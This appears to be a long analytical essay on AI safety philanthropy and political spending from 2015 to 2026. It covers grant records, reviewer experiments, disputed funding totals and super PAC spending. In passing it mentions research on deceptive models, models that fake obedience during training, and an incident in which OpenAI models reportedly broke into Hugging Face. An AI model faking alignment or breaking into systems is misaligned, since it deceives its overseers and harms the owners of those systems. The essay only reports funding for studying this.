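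In *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers*, Nakamura, Mann and colleagues (2021) removed everything that identified the applicant or institution from applications the NIH had already reviewed, then had new reviewers score the original and redacted versions. Hiding identities closed only part of the gap between Black and white applicants, as Taffe (2021) explains in *Blinding peer review*.

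Reviewers respond much more strongly to the substance of a project than to a name. In *Assessment of Grant Peer Reviewers' Tolerance for Risk in Research Proposals*, Gallo and Schmaling had 605 experienced reviewers score mock summaries of a proposal. Each reviewer scored a sound version and a version with a weakness, in random order. The odds of a worse score were about 15 times higher if the lead researcher lacked experience and about 22 times higher if the team had done no pilot study, though both estimates are very uncertain. A label falls between a name and a weakness, since it can suggest something about the project without changing it. None of these experiments tested labels, philanthropists or philanthropists' staff.

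### An experiment that would test the funding claim

The direct test would be to give real reviewers identical proposals in different words. The three hypothetical projects on medical software, bioweapons and deceptive models would do as a start:

| Project | One title | Another title |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates in cancer software | Racial fairness in cancer detection | Diagnostic reliability across patient groups |
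| Help with bioweapons | Catastrophic-risk testing of AI models | Biosecurity testing of AI models |
| Deceptive models | Early signs of AI loss of control | Dishonest behaviour in AI agents |

The two versions of each proposal would have different titles and opening paragraphs but the same methods, team and budget. Independent researchers would first check that both versions honestly describe the work. Each reviewer would then see only one randomly chosen version of any project, so that nobody could compare the two and guess the experiment's purpose.

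Reviewers would score the proposals and then divide a fixed sum among them. This forces a choice, as a real budget does, and would show whether money that a label attracts to one project comes out of another. The researchers should also record how much reviewers disagree. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader found in *Choose Your Moments* that scientists typically prefer to fund projects that reviewers disagree about, so a label that increases disagreement could affect funding without changing the average score.

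If reviewers approved 20% of proposals under one wording and 30% under the other, the experiment would need about 290 reviews of each version to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. If the true difference were five percentage points, it would need about 1,100 of each. Forscher and colleagues collected 1,236 reviews in all, which would be enough for the larger difference but not the smaller one.

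The results would be more informative if participants included scientists, foundation staff and government officials. If officials preferred "diagnostic reliability" to "racial fairness" and scientists did not, labels would matter mainly where officials control grants. If no group preferred either label, any effect of framing on funding would have to come from earlier steps, such as researchers' choice of which projects to propose.

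Government panels would be the easiest to study, because they have many reviewers who are used to reading proposals from strangers. Researchers could use old applications, as Nakamura and colleagues did, so that no applicant would lose a grant because of the experiment. Political appointees would probably refuse to take part.

Philanthropy would be harder to study. A grant investigator at Coefficient Giving may know the people behind a project, so a made-up proposal would not fool them for long. The foundation could instead test the senior staff who read the investigators' memos. An investigator could write two versions of a memo, each in a different vocabulary, and a coin toss could decide which version the senior staff read. But with so few people making the decisions, it might take years to collect enough decisions to compare.

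## What philanthropic grant records show, 2015 to 2026

Foundations publish many of their grants with a date, an amount and a short explanation, so a reader can compare how a funder described AI risk with what it paid for. The records have gaps because funders keep some grants private and often announce money long before they spend it.

In 2014 Elon Musk called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat", according to Inside Philanthropy's *$10 Million Isn't Much to Fight Humanity's "Biggest Existential Threat"*. But the research programme he funded in January 2015 aimed to keep AI "beneficial to humanity". Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), a reprint of the announcement, quotes his reason for giving, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", and says he agreed with them. Musk was already worried before the researchers' open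 letter, so the letter may have affected only when he gave and to whom.

Nearly 300 teams applied to the Future of Life Institute for funding, and a review panel chose 37. Musk had capped the round at $6 million, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 so that the panel could fund all the proposals it thought strongest. Three winning projects tried to teach AI systems human preferences by having them observe human behaviour, and another, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concerned superintelligent systems. The panel also funded a study of AI's economic effects and a project on keeping AI-driven weapons under human control. A programme against an "existential threat" would have had little reason to fund the economics study, so the milder wording probably widened the range of research funded.

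The Future of Life Institute (2015) announced the grants in July, the week a new Terminator film opened. Max Tegmark, its president, said the danger of the Terminator scenario was that it "distracts from the real issues posed by future AI". In 2023, critics said the institute and its letter calling for a pause also distracted from the real issues.

The competition's rules also affected what got funded. Reviewers favoured proposals under $100,000, and Open Philanthropy suspected that the small sums had put off some strong applicants. It thought this might partly explain why deep learning, the technique behind today's chatbots, was under-represented. A list of grants can therefore lean towards one kind of research for reasons unrelated to how people describe the risk.

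### Open Philanthropy's case and its technical grants

In 2016, Holden Karnofsky explained Open Philanthropy's interest in AI risk in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He judged the subject by its importance, how neglected it was, and whether work at the time could help. He saw at least a 10% chance that "transformative AI", which would change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, would arrive within 20 years. He ranked misuse and accidents above job loss because he expected job loss to develop gradually, do less extreme damage and get more attention from others. He wrote that the risks he had in mind did not apply to the AI systems of 2016.

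A funder who reasons like this will pass over most present-harm research without being hostile to it. Press coverage should also do little to persuade such a funder to support a subject, since publicity may attract other donors and make the subject less neglected. Karnofsky disliked the publicity AI risk already had. He thought alarming coverage could bring premature regulation and turn AI researchers against the subject, and he believed efforts to raise its profile had already contributed to inaccurate coverage.

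Personal contacts probably influenced him more. His staff asked to speak with 35 AI researchers and spoke with 25. He also worried that his close advisers and the effective altruism community had become an "echo chamber" for his views. A funder could encounter a framing of AI risk through such a circle.

Open Philanthropy's public grants for technical AI safety research peaked in 2022 and then fell, although talk of extinction from AI surged in the spring of 2023. According to one count of its database from the autumn of 2024, it had made $28 million in technical safety grants so far that year. About 68% of the money went to evaluations and benchmarks, which test what AI models can do. Excluding those, the total had fallen by about 80% in two years.

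The count was rough because it sorted most grants by name alone, missed grants the foundation had not yet published and left out training programmes recorded under another heading. The fall was therefore probably smaller than it looks. But if public alarm drove the spending, the spending should have grown in 2023 and 2024.

Lack of staff is a better explanation. Peter Favaloro, who worked on these grants, wrote that the foundation had too few technical grantmakers and had struggled to hire more. For a time after November 2022, only one person there worked primarily on funding technical research. Favaloro added that his team looked for opportunities it had missed and found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start.

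Evaluations received a large share of the year's money because Open Philanthropy had published a call for proposals on benchmarks, and much of the money went to people who answered it. The wording of a call affects which research gets funded, because researchers propose what the funder asks for. But the staff write the call after deciding what they want to fund, so the wording reflects a decision they have already made.

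One grantmaker defended the evaluations partly by arguing that they show people what models can do, which may make companies more willing to add safeguards. On this view, the foundation was paying for evidence that would change how others saw the risk.

The next call, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), was much broader. It asked researchers to prepare for systems that "might pursue goals that no one gave them". Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP Research Areas* (2025) listed about twenty topics, including models that fake obedience during training, ways to read a model's internal workings and theories of what training tends to produce. The focus had broadened within months, so the 68% of 2024 did not reflect a settled preference for testing.

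### The six large funders of 2026

In 2025 Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy had become, made 226 public grants worth about $400 million in its AI and general catastrophic-risk programmes. This total includes policy work and training, so it is not comparable with the $28 million of the year before. The foundation expects to give at least $1 billion for AI safety in 2026. The other large funders are also growing, with one exception:

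| Funder | How it names its field | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | "Transformative AI" | $400 million | $1 billion or more |
| Longview Philanthropy | "Frontier AI" and "digital minds" | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | "AI resilience" | none | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | Misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems | $30 million | $100 million |
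| Survival and Flourishing Fund | "Survival and flourishing" | $35 million | $20–40 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | "AI safety science" | $10 million | $20 million |

Together these funders gave about $535 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.75 billion in 2026, roughly three times as much. The forecasts vary in quality. The Longview figure assumes the second half of the year will match the first, and the figures for the OpenAI Foundation and Schmidt Sciences are estimates from partial announcements. Some money may also be counted twice, since funders give to one another's projects. Critics of this spending have published their own tallies.

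The names are a poor guide to what each funder supports. "Flourishing" is the mildest term in the table, but Jaan Tallinn, who funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, wants some of the strictest limits on AI, including speed limits on development and off-switches. "Resilience" at the OpenAI Foundation covers defences against biological and cyber attacks, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people, so it includes both catastrophic risks and a present harm. Schmidt Sciences funds safety research at universities, but most of its AI money goes to beneficial uses of AI and to making AI more capable.

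One laboratory can fit several of these descriptions. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the group's principal supporters. If a project can satisfy three funders that use different vocabularies, its choice of vocabulary is unlikely to decide whether any of them funds it.

Some donors fund only work that fits their view of the risk. *My Grantmaking Strategy for Surviving Superintelligence* starts from the view that superintelligence would almost certainly cause an existential catastrophe at the current level of alignment theory. The strategy is therefore "focused narrowly" on projects that might delay or avert unaligned superintelligence, including technical work ambitious enough to apply to systems far more capable than people. A proposal to test today's chatbots for bias would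 be rejected however it was framed, because the donor decides grants by this belief, which the framing only describes.

Funders can also use a frame to recruit people who don't see themselves as working on AI safety. In its call *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), Astralis Foundation joins Macroscopic Ventures in offering about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can help. The call mentions chip supply, independent testing and checking international agreements. A trade policy specialist might respond to this call but not to one for alignment research.

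The largest single technical grant went to Resolution, a nonprofit founded in June 2026. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes $108 million as certain and the other $52 million as dependent on hiring and computing needs. Resolution plans to have AI systems do much of the theoretical work on alignment. It hopes to find methods that justify more confidence than today's, or evidence of why alignment is hard. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026).

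Resolution gave two reasons for asking for so much money then, neither of them about public opinion. AI systems had become good enough to make real progress on theory, and donors could now move large sums quickly.

The grant is more than five times the $28 million total in the 2024 count. When grants are this large, how the money is divided among research topics depends on a handful of judgements each year, so a statistical study of whether headlines influence funding would have very little data.

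### Ford, MacArthur and the joint pledges

Research on present harms has mostly had different funders. Its main supporters include the Ford Foundation and the MacArthur Foundation, which have large endowments from industrial and insurance fortunes and fund many social causes besides AI.

On 1 November 2023, during the British government's summit on AI safety, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that ten foundations had joined an effort to make AI serve the public. Two of the foundations' own announcements indicate that much of the $200 million attached to the effort predates the pledge, although news reports treated it as new. The MacArthur Foundation's *Ten Foundations Commit to Progress on AI in the Public Interest* describes the foundations as "already investing" more than $200 million, and Open Society Foundations' *Open Society and Other Funders Launch New Initiative* describes $200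 million "invested in this field". Beasley (2023), in *Major foundations form $200M funding coalition for ethical AI use*, instead reported that the coalition "will invest" at least that much. Nobody specified the years the sum covers.

The pledge's wording drew on Harris's framework, with five priorities that included democracy, workers' rights and international rules. Open Society gave examples such as racially biased "risk scoring" tools that keep people in prison. Omidyar Network wrote in *Philanthropies Launch New Initiative to Ensure AI Advances the Public Interest* that it wanted to steer AI away from "both current and extreme harms", so at least one of the ten did not see the two concerns as competing.

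Opponents framed the same funding as partisan. The Daily Caller News Foundation (2023) described the funders as "largely liberal organizations" and said they had paid groups that tried to censor conservatives. Six of the ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, still joined a larger commitment two years later.

In October 2025, the MacArthur Foundation announced Humanity AI, a new commitment of $500 million over five years, or about $100 million a year, in *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. Humanity AI's five areas are democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. The new members included foundations with a long interest in the arts and education, such as Mellon and Lumina.

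The announcement does not mention race, bias or discrimination. It lists automated decisions about loans, a standard subject of research on discrimination, under "security" beside driverless cars. The announcement came two months after President Trump's order on federal grants, and the foundations may have wanted safer wording, but the new members' interests could explain the change just as well. The same broad heading already covers work by the companies' critics. The MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI by and for People* includes $2 million to the AI Now Institute for its work on "national security and AI". Finding out whether the money changed AI Now's research would require comparing its reports from before and after the grant.

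Humanity AI's funders also intend to influence how people talk about AI. Siegel Family Endowment's *Who Controls AI?* describes a common story in which the public must trust technology executives to guide the future, and says the fund exists to "challenge that story". This supports the explanation that funders pay to promote particular framings. Catastrophic-risk funders have also supported communications work, so neither side can claim that only the other's message is funded.

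Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* reports that the shared fund first gave $8 million to 12 organisations and set aside $10 million for an open competition, so less money has been granted than the title suggests. The individual foundations also make their own grants under the Humanity AI name. When Humanity AI (2026) opened the competition on 10 September, it limited applications to community-led projects in education, work, and the arts. A union that wants a say in how a hospital uses AI could apply, but a statistician who wants to measure that software's errors would need a community partner to lead the project.

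### Grunewald's test of displacement

In late 2023 Erich Grunewald examined whether the focus on existential risk had diverted money and attention from present harms. He noticed that people on both sides asserted an answer but almost nobody had looked for evidence. He disclosed that he worked in AI governance and was closer to the people who worry about catastrophe, and said the views were his own.

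His grant records covered three groups: Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League, Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute and AI for the People.

| Funder and recipient | Grants up to 2021 | Grants in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Ford to the Algorithmic Justice League | $0.21 million (2019), $0.20 million (2020), $0.57 million over five years (2021) | $1.33 million over three years |
| Ford to the Distributed AI Research Institute | $1.00 million over three years (2021) | $1.10 million over two years |
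| Ford to AI for the People | $0.30 million (2021) | None listed |
| MacArthur to the Algorithmic Justice League | None listed | $0.50 million over two years |
| MacArthur to the Distributed AI Research Institute | $1.00 million over two years (2021) | None listed |
| MacArthur to AI for the People | $0.20 million over two years (2021) | $0.35 million over two years |

The grant total hardly changed, from $3.07 million in 2021 to $3.28 million in 2023, but some groups received much more per year. Ford's grants to the Algorithmic Justice League rose from about $114,000 a year in 2021 to about $443,000 a year in 2023. Ford approved its 2023 grants in August, after months of headlines about extinction, which is evidence against the idea that those headlines immediately cut off funding. Grunewald accepted that grant decisions take months and that a slower or milder loss remained possible.

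He also read the November 2023 pledge as a new intention to give more than $200 million, but the foundations were already investing much of that money, so the pledge is weaker evidence than he supposed. Three well-known groups cannot represent the whole field. Gebru and Buolamwini became more famous during the dispute, and a small organisation without a famous founder might have fared worse.

Grunewald then used Google search data from January 2022 onwards to test whether a rise in searches about existential risk led to fewer searches for 14 topics, such as algorithmic bias, copyright, Gebru and the AI Now Institute. A new chatbot makes people search more for everything to do with AI, so he controlled for general interest in AI when estimating the effect of interest in existential risk.

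He measured the effects in standard deviations, which reflect how much searches for each topic normally vary. A rise of 0.3 would take a topic from the middle of its usual range to about the 62nd percentile. Most of the 14 effects were too small to distinguish from zero. A rise of one standard deviation in interest in existential risk was associated with a fall of 0.3 in interest in copyright, but with rises of 0.3 for the Algorithmic Justice League and 0.4 for the linguist Emily Bender, another critic of the talk of extinction. It was also associated with a fall of about 0.1 in searches for "AI ethics", which was small but distinguishable from zero. Over the whole period, raw interest in both copyright and AI ethics rose strongly.

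The model is valid only if no outside factor raises or lowers both kinds of search together, and Grunewald conceded that one probably does. For example, a newspaper interview in which Bender attacks the talk of extinction would raise both. The model would then attribute to existential risk an increase caused by the argument between the two camps.

He did find weak evidence of crowding out at the British summit, where three of the four discussions about risks concerned subjects related to existential risk. He considered it weak because an international summit had good reason to choose global dangers. He later decided that the question of distraction mattered less than he had thought, because people who agreed about the size of each risk would have no reason to argue about it.

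### The same test with later figures

Present-harm funders have not cut their spending since 2023, as far as their announcements show, but catastrophic-risk funders' spending has grown much faster. In 2025, the six catastrophic-risk funders in the table gave more than five times the average yearly amount Humanity AI has promised. They forecast giving about 17 times that amount in 2026.

One kind of research can receive a smaller share of funding without losing money to the other. Money moved between them only if a funder could have spent it on either. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, who provide most of Coefficient Giving's money, had for years chosen causes by how important and neglected they were. They probably would not have funded the Algorithmic Justice League even if the 2023 extinction statement had never appeared. The Ford Foundation did not end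 its technology grants to pay for alignment research.

The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, is a better place to look because it funds both kinds of work from one budget. In 2025 it launched a $50 million "People-First AI Fund" for community groups and gave nothing for AI safety. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces a second $50 million, for 163 nonprofits that provide local services, art and journalism. Its spending on "resilience" is on course to reach about $250 million, so community funding held steady while safety funding grew from nothing. But the foundation's total spending also grew, so it didn't have to cut one to fund the other. Most of the 163 nonprofits also do no research on AI's harms.

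Displacement could also happen within present-harm funding. A foundation could move money from studies of discrimination to art and education without changing its total for AI. Ford's 2023 grant to Gebru's institute ran for two years and its grant to Buolamwini's group for three, so both terms have ended. Checking whether Ford renewed them, and for how much, would be the most direct way to continue Grunewald's test.

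### How much donors' wealth explains

If wealth explains the growth, giving should rise for every cause a donor supports, including those unrelated to AI. This has happened at Coefficient Giving. Berger (2026) reported in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that it directed over $1 billion in 2025, more than 50% above the year before, and that its main donors were eager to speed up. In July 2026 it announced $1 billion for the charities that GiveWell recommends, mostly in global health (*Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*). Alarm about AI cannot explain this funding, which supports malaria nets and similar programmes.

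AI safety's share of Coefficient Giving's money also seems to have grown. It was a little under 40% in 2025, if the public grant records are nearly complete. For 2026, the forecasts for AI and GiveWell alone add up to the whole $2 billion the foundation was on course to give. That would leave nothing for farm animals, so one of the figures must be wrong, but AI's share is probably somewhat under half. Wealth can explain most of the growth in funding, but something else, such as AI progress, has to explain the rising share.

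The next wave of money would come directly from AI companies. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. According to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, the company has pledged 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at that price, and its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their stakes.

Berger's projection covers both Anthropic and OpenAI. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of Stripe that the two companies' stock market listings would create $370 billion in new charitable assets. Berger said that if the owners spent 10% of that each year, spending would be about $40 billion a year, or four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. This forecast covers all causes. If 5% went to AI safety, that would be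 $2 billion a year, more than all six large funders expect to give in 2026.

The rate of 10% may be too high. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* expects the new donors to behave like earlier ones, with payouts "closer to the floor than the ceiling". At 5%, roughly the legal minimum for American private foundations, the same assets would produce about $18 billion a year. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* warns that the money will arrive faster than anyone can absorb it. Favaloro faced the same problem in 2024, on a far smaller scale.

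None of this can have directly funded the growth so far, because the shares went on sale only in November 2026. But donors can spend before the money they expect arrives. Resolution cited the coming listing as a reason to be ambitious, and Coefficient Giving had planned for "even larger growth" in 2027 and 2028.

Wealth alone also does not determine which causes a donor funds. According to KQED, Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, discussed which charitable causes do the most good during a car ride when they were doctoral students. People who considered that question before they had money are likely to spend it on problems they already took seriously. Their wealth would then explain how much they give, while their earlier beliefs would explain which causes they choose. Framing may have influenced those beliefs, but grant records start too late to show it.

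The new money creates a conflict of interest. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies now depends on their share prices. Her example is Redwood Research, which received $36 million from Coefficient Giving. OpenAI then asked Redwood to help investigate how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Coefficient Giving was built mainly on a Facebook fortune, so the dependence she describes lies mostly in the future. A donor with shares in Anthropic might gladly pay for research on loss of control, which the company also worries about, but hesitate to pay for research that would limit its sales. Berger rejects the idea that Coefficient Giving is an "Anthropic Foundation".

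The growth has continued despite damage to the effective altruism label. The movement lost much of its reputation in 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange of Sam Bankman-Fried, its most famous donor, collapsed. Berger told Smith that the term "definitely has a lot of baggage". Semafor's *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026) forecasts that tens of billions of dollars will reach the movement. A label's bad reputation may matter more to politicians and job applicants than to donors who joined before the reputation suffered.

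### Whether the words or the money changed first

The records contain examples of both orders:

| Episode | Change of words | Change of money |
|---|---|---|
| Musk's programme | Open letter on "beneficial" AI, 11 January 2015 | Gift announced 15 January 2015 |
| Extinction warnings | Surge in spring 2023 | Open Philanthropy's technical grants peaked in 2022 and had fallen by 2024 |
| Pledge by ten foundations | Harris's priorities adopted 1 November 2023 | Much of the $200 million already invested |
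| Coefficient Giving's name | November 2025 | Money from outside donors more than doubled over 2025 |
| Humanity AI | "People-centred" wording, October 2025 | First shared grants in 2026 |
| Grant to Resolution | Public alarm surged in September 2026 | Grant announced in July 2026 |

The framing came before the funding for both Musk and Humanity AI, and in both cases people connected to the funding helped choose it. Musk had attended the conference that produced the letter, and Humanity AI's funders wrote their own announcement. The extinction warnings of 2023 are the best example of a frame that spread widely before funders could respond, but the technical grants that should have benefited from it declined.

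Coefficient Giving's new name is a clear case of framing that changed after the funding did. In an interview with Stanford PACS (2026), a university centre that studies philanthropy, Tuna said the name marked a new chapter as an organisation with many donors. Most of 2025's outside money must already have come in or been on its way when the name appeared, so the name can't have attracted that money, though it may attract further donors.

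Resolution's grant followed progress in AI. It took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation, so the talks must have begun by the end of May 2026, before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September. The wording of Coefficient Giving's appeals has changed little while its spending has risen sharply. Its *Project Tailwind*, a 2026 call for people to start new AI safety organisations, opens with the warning that the world "is not ready for transformative AI". Karnofsky used the same term for the same idea ten years earlier.

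Six weeks is faster than the two to six months Coefficient Giving's investigations usually take. A grant responding to Coxon's warning could therefore have appeared as early as late October 2026, before Anthropic's listing. From late November onwards, higher totals could come from either the alarm or the new wealth. Humanity AI's competition shows that timing alone can mislead, because it opened two days after Coxon's posts but used money the fund had set aside months before.

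How funders divide their money among causes would be easier to interpret than the total they give. New wealth should raise spending on global health, farm animals and AI together. If the September alarm changed donors' minds, research on loss of control should get a larger share of the money, even from funders with no link to Anthropic.

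## Campaign spending and the disputed totals

Some donors fund the public debate about AI by buying election ads, supporting advocacy groups, sponsoring YouTube videos and paying journalists' salaries. If money shapes the framing of AI risk, these payments are the most likely place to see it. Each side has added up the other's spending, and the totals range from millions of dollars to $43 billion, partly because some count promised money as spending.

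### The "doomer industrial complex"

In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI and crypto "czar", wrote on X that Americans distrusted AI because a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had paid to make them distrust it. According to Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, Sacks was alleging a $1 billion plot by effective altruist donors, including Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried. As evidence that "propaganda money" had worked, Sacks cited polling in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States.

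The two countries differ in their press, their politics and much else, so the poll can't show what effect donors had on American opinion. Americans' worries don't fit the charge well either. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Fortune that most people fear cheating, bias and job loss, not the risks the billionaires talk about. Extinction ranked last in the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues.

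The timing also fits poorly with Sacks's account. *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), a Washington Post story reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that for a decade the donors mostly tried to persuade elite institutions, which produced staff for AI companies, think tanks and the government. Their push to reach the public through video creators was still recent in April 2026.

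Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups that warn about AI. She argues that a few EA donors built the movement from the top down. Open Philanthropy, which she named as by far the largest donor, replied that technology had greatly improved human life, that AI also posed unprecedented risks, and that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage them. It objected to being portrayed as a prophet of doom but did not address the $1 billion figure. Adelstein responded that a risk is no less serious because some rich people believe in it. That is right, but it doesn't answer Weiss-Blatt's claim about who organised the warnings.

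### How half a billion became $2.879 billion

Weiss-Blatt's *2023*, a Techdirt review of that year's alarm about AI, reported that EA organisations had put half a billion dollars into work on existential risk from AI since 2014, mainly through Open Philanthropy. She compiled this early total from funders' websites and public lists of donations. It excludes research on jobs, fairness, privacy and disinformation, so it can't be compared with all spending on AI's harms.

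Another count reached $883 million. In a post saved in *Test Information Space*, a public collection of bookmarks, Weiss-Blatt pointed out that neither figure included the Future of Life Institute's $665 million. Adding it brought the totals to about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion, and she put the field's total at "over $1 Billion".

The $665 million is the value, at the time, of the cryptocurrency Vitalik Buterin gave the institute in 2021. It measures what one organisation received, while the other figures measure what funders paid out. If the institute spends part of the gift on grants, a total that includes both the gift and the grants counts that part twice. The gift is also hard to reconcile with Weiss-Blatt's 2023 article, which attributed nearly 90% of the institute's funds to Elon Musk.

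In October 2026 she published a new total of $2.879 billion:

| Component | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $2.034 billion | 71% |
| Future of Life Institute network | $486.2 million | 17% |
| Three others | $216 million, $112.4 million and $30 million | 12% |

Other figures allow a rough check of the Coefficient Giving component. By Weiss-Blatt's own count, the foundation had spent at most $500 million by the end of 2023. It made about $400 million in public grants in 2025. That leaves more than $1.1 billion of the component for 2024 and the first nine or ten months of 2026, although the foundation expected to give about $1 billion or somewhat more in all of 2026.

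The $2.034 billion total could come from treating the 2026 forecast as money already spent. Adding $500 million, $400 million and $1 billion gives $1.9 billion, and 2024 spending could easily account for the rest. But a series of very large grants before October would produce a similar total, as would counting Coefficient Giving's work on catastrophes unrelated to AI, some of which may be included in the $400 million. Some grants, such as the $160 million for Resolution, are also partly promises.

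Transfers between organisations can also inflate the totals. For example, adding Open Philanthropy's grants to the Future of Life Institute's counts Open Philanthropy's share of the 2015 competition twice. That sum was small, but the word "network" in the second component suggests several linked bodies, and if one of them finances another, their combined budget is larger than their combined spending.

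Only part of the $2.879 billion pays for research. The rest includes policy work, training and campaigning. Resolution's grant, Redwood Research's $36 million and the roughly $35 million that Epoch AI's *Funders* lists from Coefficient Giving since March 2025 add up to about $231 million, or 8% of the total. Without Resolution's conditional money, the share is 6%. Both shares are minimums, because they leave out many smaller grants to universities and laboratories. They also depend on what counts as safety research, since Epoch AI studies trends in AI, such as the growth of data centres, and doesn't design safeguards.

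### The Bull Moose Project's $43 billion

In spring 2026, the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, published a much larger total. *The $43 Billion Machine* combines $5.9 billion that EA donors and people connected with Anthropic have "deployed" with $37.8 billion that they have promised. About 86% of the total is therefore money they had not yet given away. Most of the promised money seems to come from the Anthropic co-founders' pledge, which doesn't commit them to spending it on AI or politics.

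The largest part of the $5.9 billion is $3.9 billion in grants from Coefficient Giving, which has spent heavily on global health. The Bull Moose Project describes the whole pipeline as serving "left-of-center causes", so its description also covers spending on malaria nets.

The group also describes its political figure inconsistently. The report's summary says that the donors made over $611 million in political gifts, 99.8% of them to Democrats. But Buzzetti, in *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report*, applies the 99.8% only to donations by Anthropic's founders, board and employees, and describes the entire $6 billion as support for Democrats and left-wing causes. The New York Post then reported that the $611 million included gifts to AI safety organisations such as the Future of Life Institute, which is not a Democratic campaign. Moskovitz's $135 million is 22% of the $611 million. The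 other named donors include Reid Hoffman, an early backer of OpenAI.

An upper limit on the research share is about half of the $5.9 billion, or 7% of the headline total. This assumes that 40% of all Coefficient Giving's grants, about $1.6 billion, went to AI. AI's share of the grants was nearly that high in 2025 but probably lower in earlier years. The estimate also assumes that everything left after the Coefficient Giving grants and the political gifts, about $1.4 billion, went to AI, and that every dollar of both sums paid for research.

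Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* examines how the figures reached the public. The Bull Moose Project shares an address and financial ties with the Conservative Partnership Institute, which President Trump's former chief of staff oversees. The Post's article quoted Nathan Leamer on the "huge ecosystem pushing AI doomerism" and identified him as the head of Build American AI, but didn't say who funds the group.

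### The industry's side

Build American AI belongs to a network that AI investors and executives have financed since August 2025. The network's main organization is Leading the Future, a super PAC whose backers include the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Super PACs may spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't give to candidates or coordinate with them, and they must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) explains that Build American AI is a nonprofit and doesn't have to disclose its donors.

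Industry groups, like safety donors, announce larger sums than appear in official records, but filings make the industry's totals easier to check. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) uses filings to report that Leading the Future raised $50.1 million in 2025. It raised another $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, for a total of about $75 million. Yet Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that the network announced over $140 million in April. The difference could be pledges that donors hadn't yet paid, or money for Build American AI that nobody has to report.

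Transfers between committees can also inflate the totals. Leading the Future moved $20 million to two affiliates in the second quarter, half to Think Big, which backs Democrats, and half to American Mission, which backs Republicans. According to Citation Needed, a project that tracks AI campaign money, American Mission has raised only $250,000 but spent $16.3 million. Adding up what each committee received, including transfers, would count the $20 million twice, so adding up what each spent would give a roughly correct total.

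The filings also don't show where the money ends up. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) describes a complaint by the Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for stricter election finance rules. The center alleges that Think Big and American Mission each sent over 90% of their spending to two Delaware companies, which registered on the same day and list mail centres as their addresses. By late October, Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) put the payments through such companies at over $30 million.

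Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, which wants tighter rules than Leading the Future does, and barred it from spending the money on elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million from AI companies and their leaders to super PACs and groups that hide their donors. That total includes both OpenAI's side and Anthropic's, so it measures the industry's political activity, not its support for any one view of risk.

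Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries. They spent $21.3 million of this on a single contest in New York, where Alex Bores, who wrote an AI safety bill in the state legislature, was running for Congress. That was more than Humanity AI's first grants and open competition combined. Bores lost, but he said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

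The networks became more cautious in the general election, putting only 5% of their direct spending into contested races. Campaign finance experts attribute this to public anger about data centres and jobs. Leading the Future still had $34 million unspent. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed lost. But Republicans did badly everywhere that day, so the defeats are weak evidence about the effect of the AI money.

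Much of this spending had nothing to do with how people describe AI. Koltai (2026) analysed more than 300 video campaigns in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. One ad praised a Utah Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA", and another called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". The sponsors seem to want friendly legislators, regardless of what those legislators campaign on.

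### Paying creators

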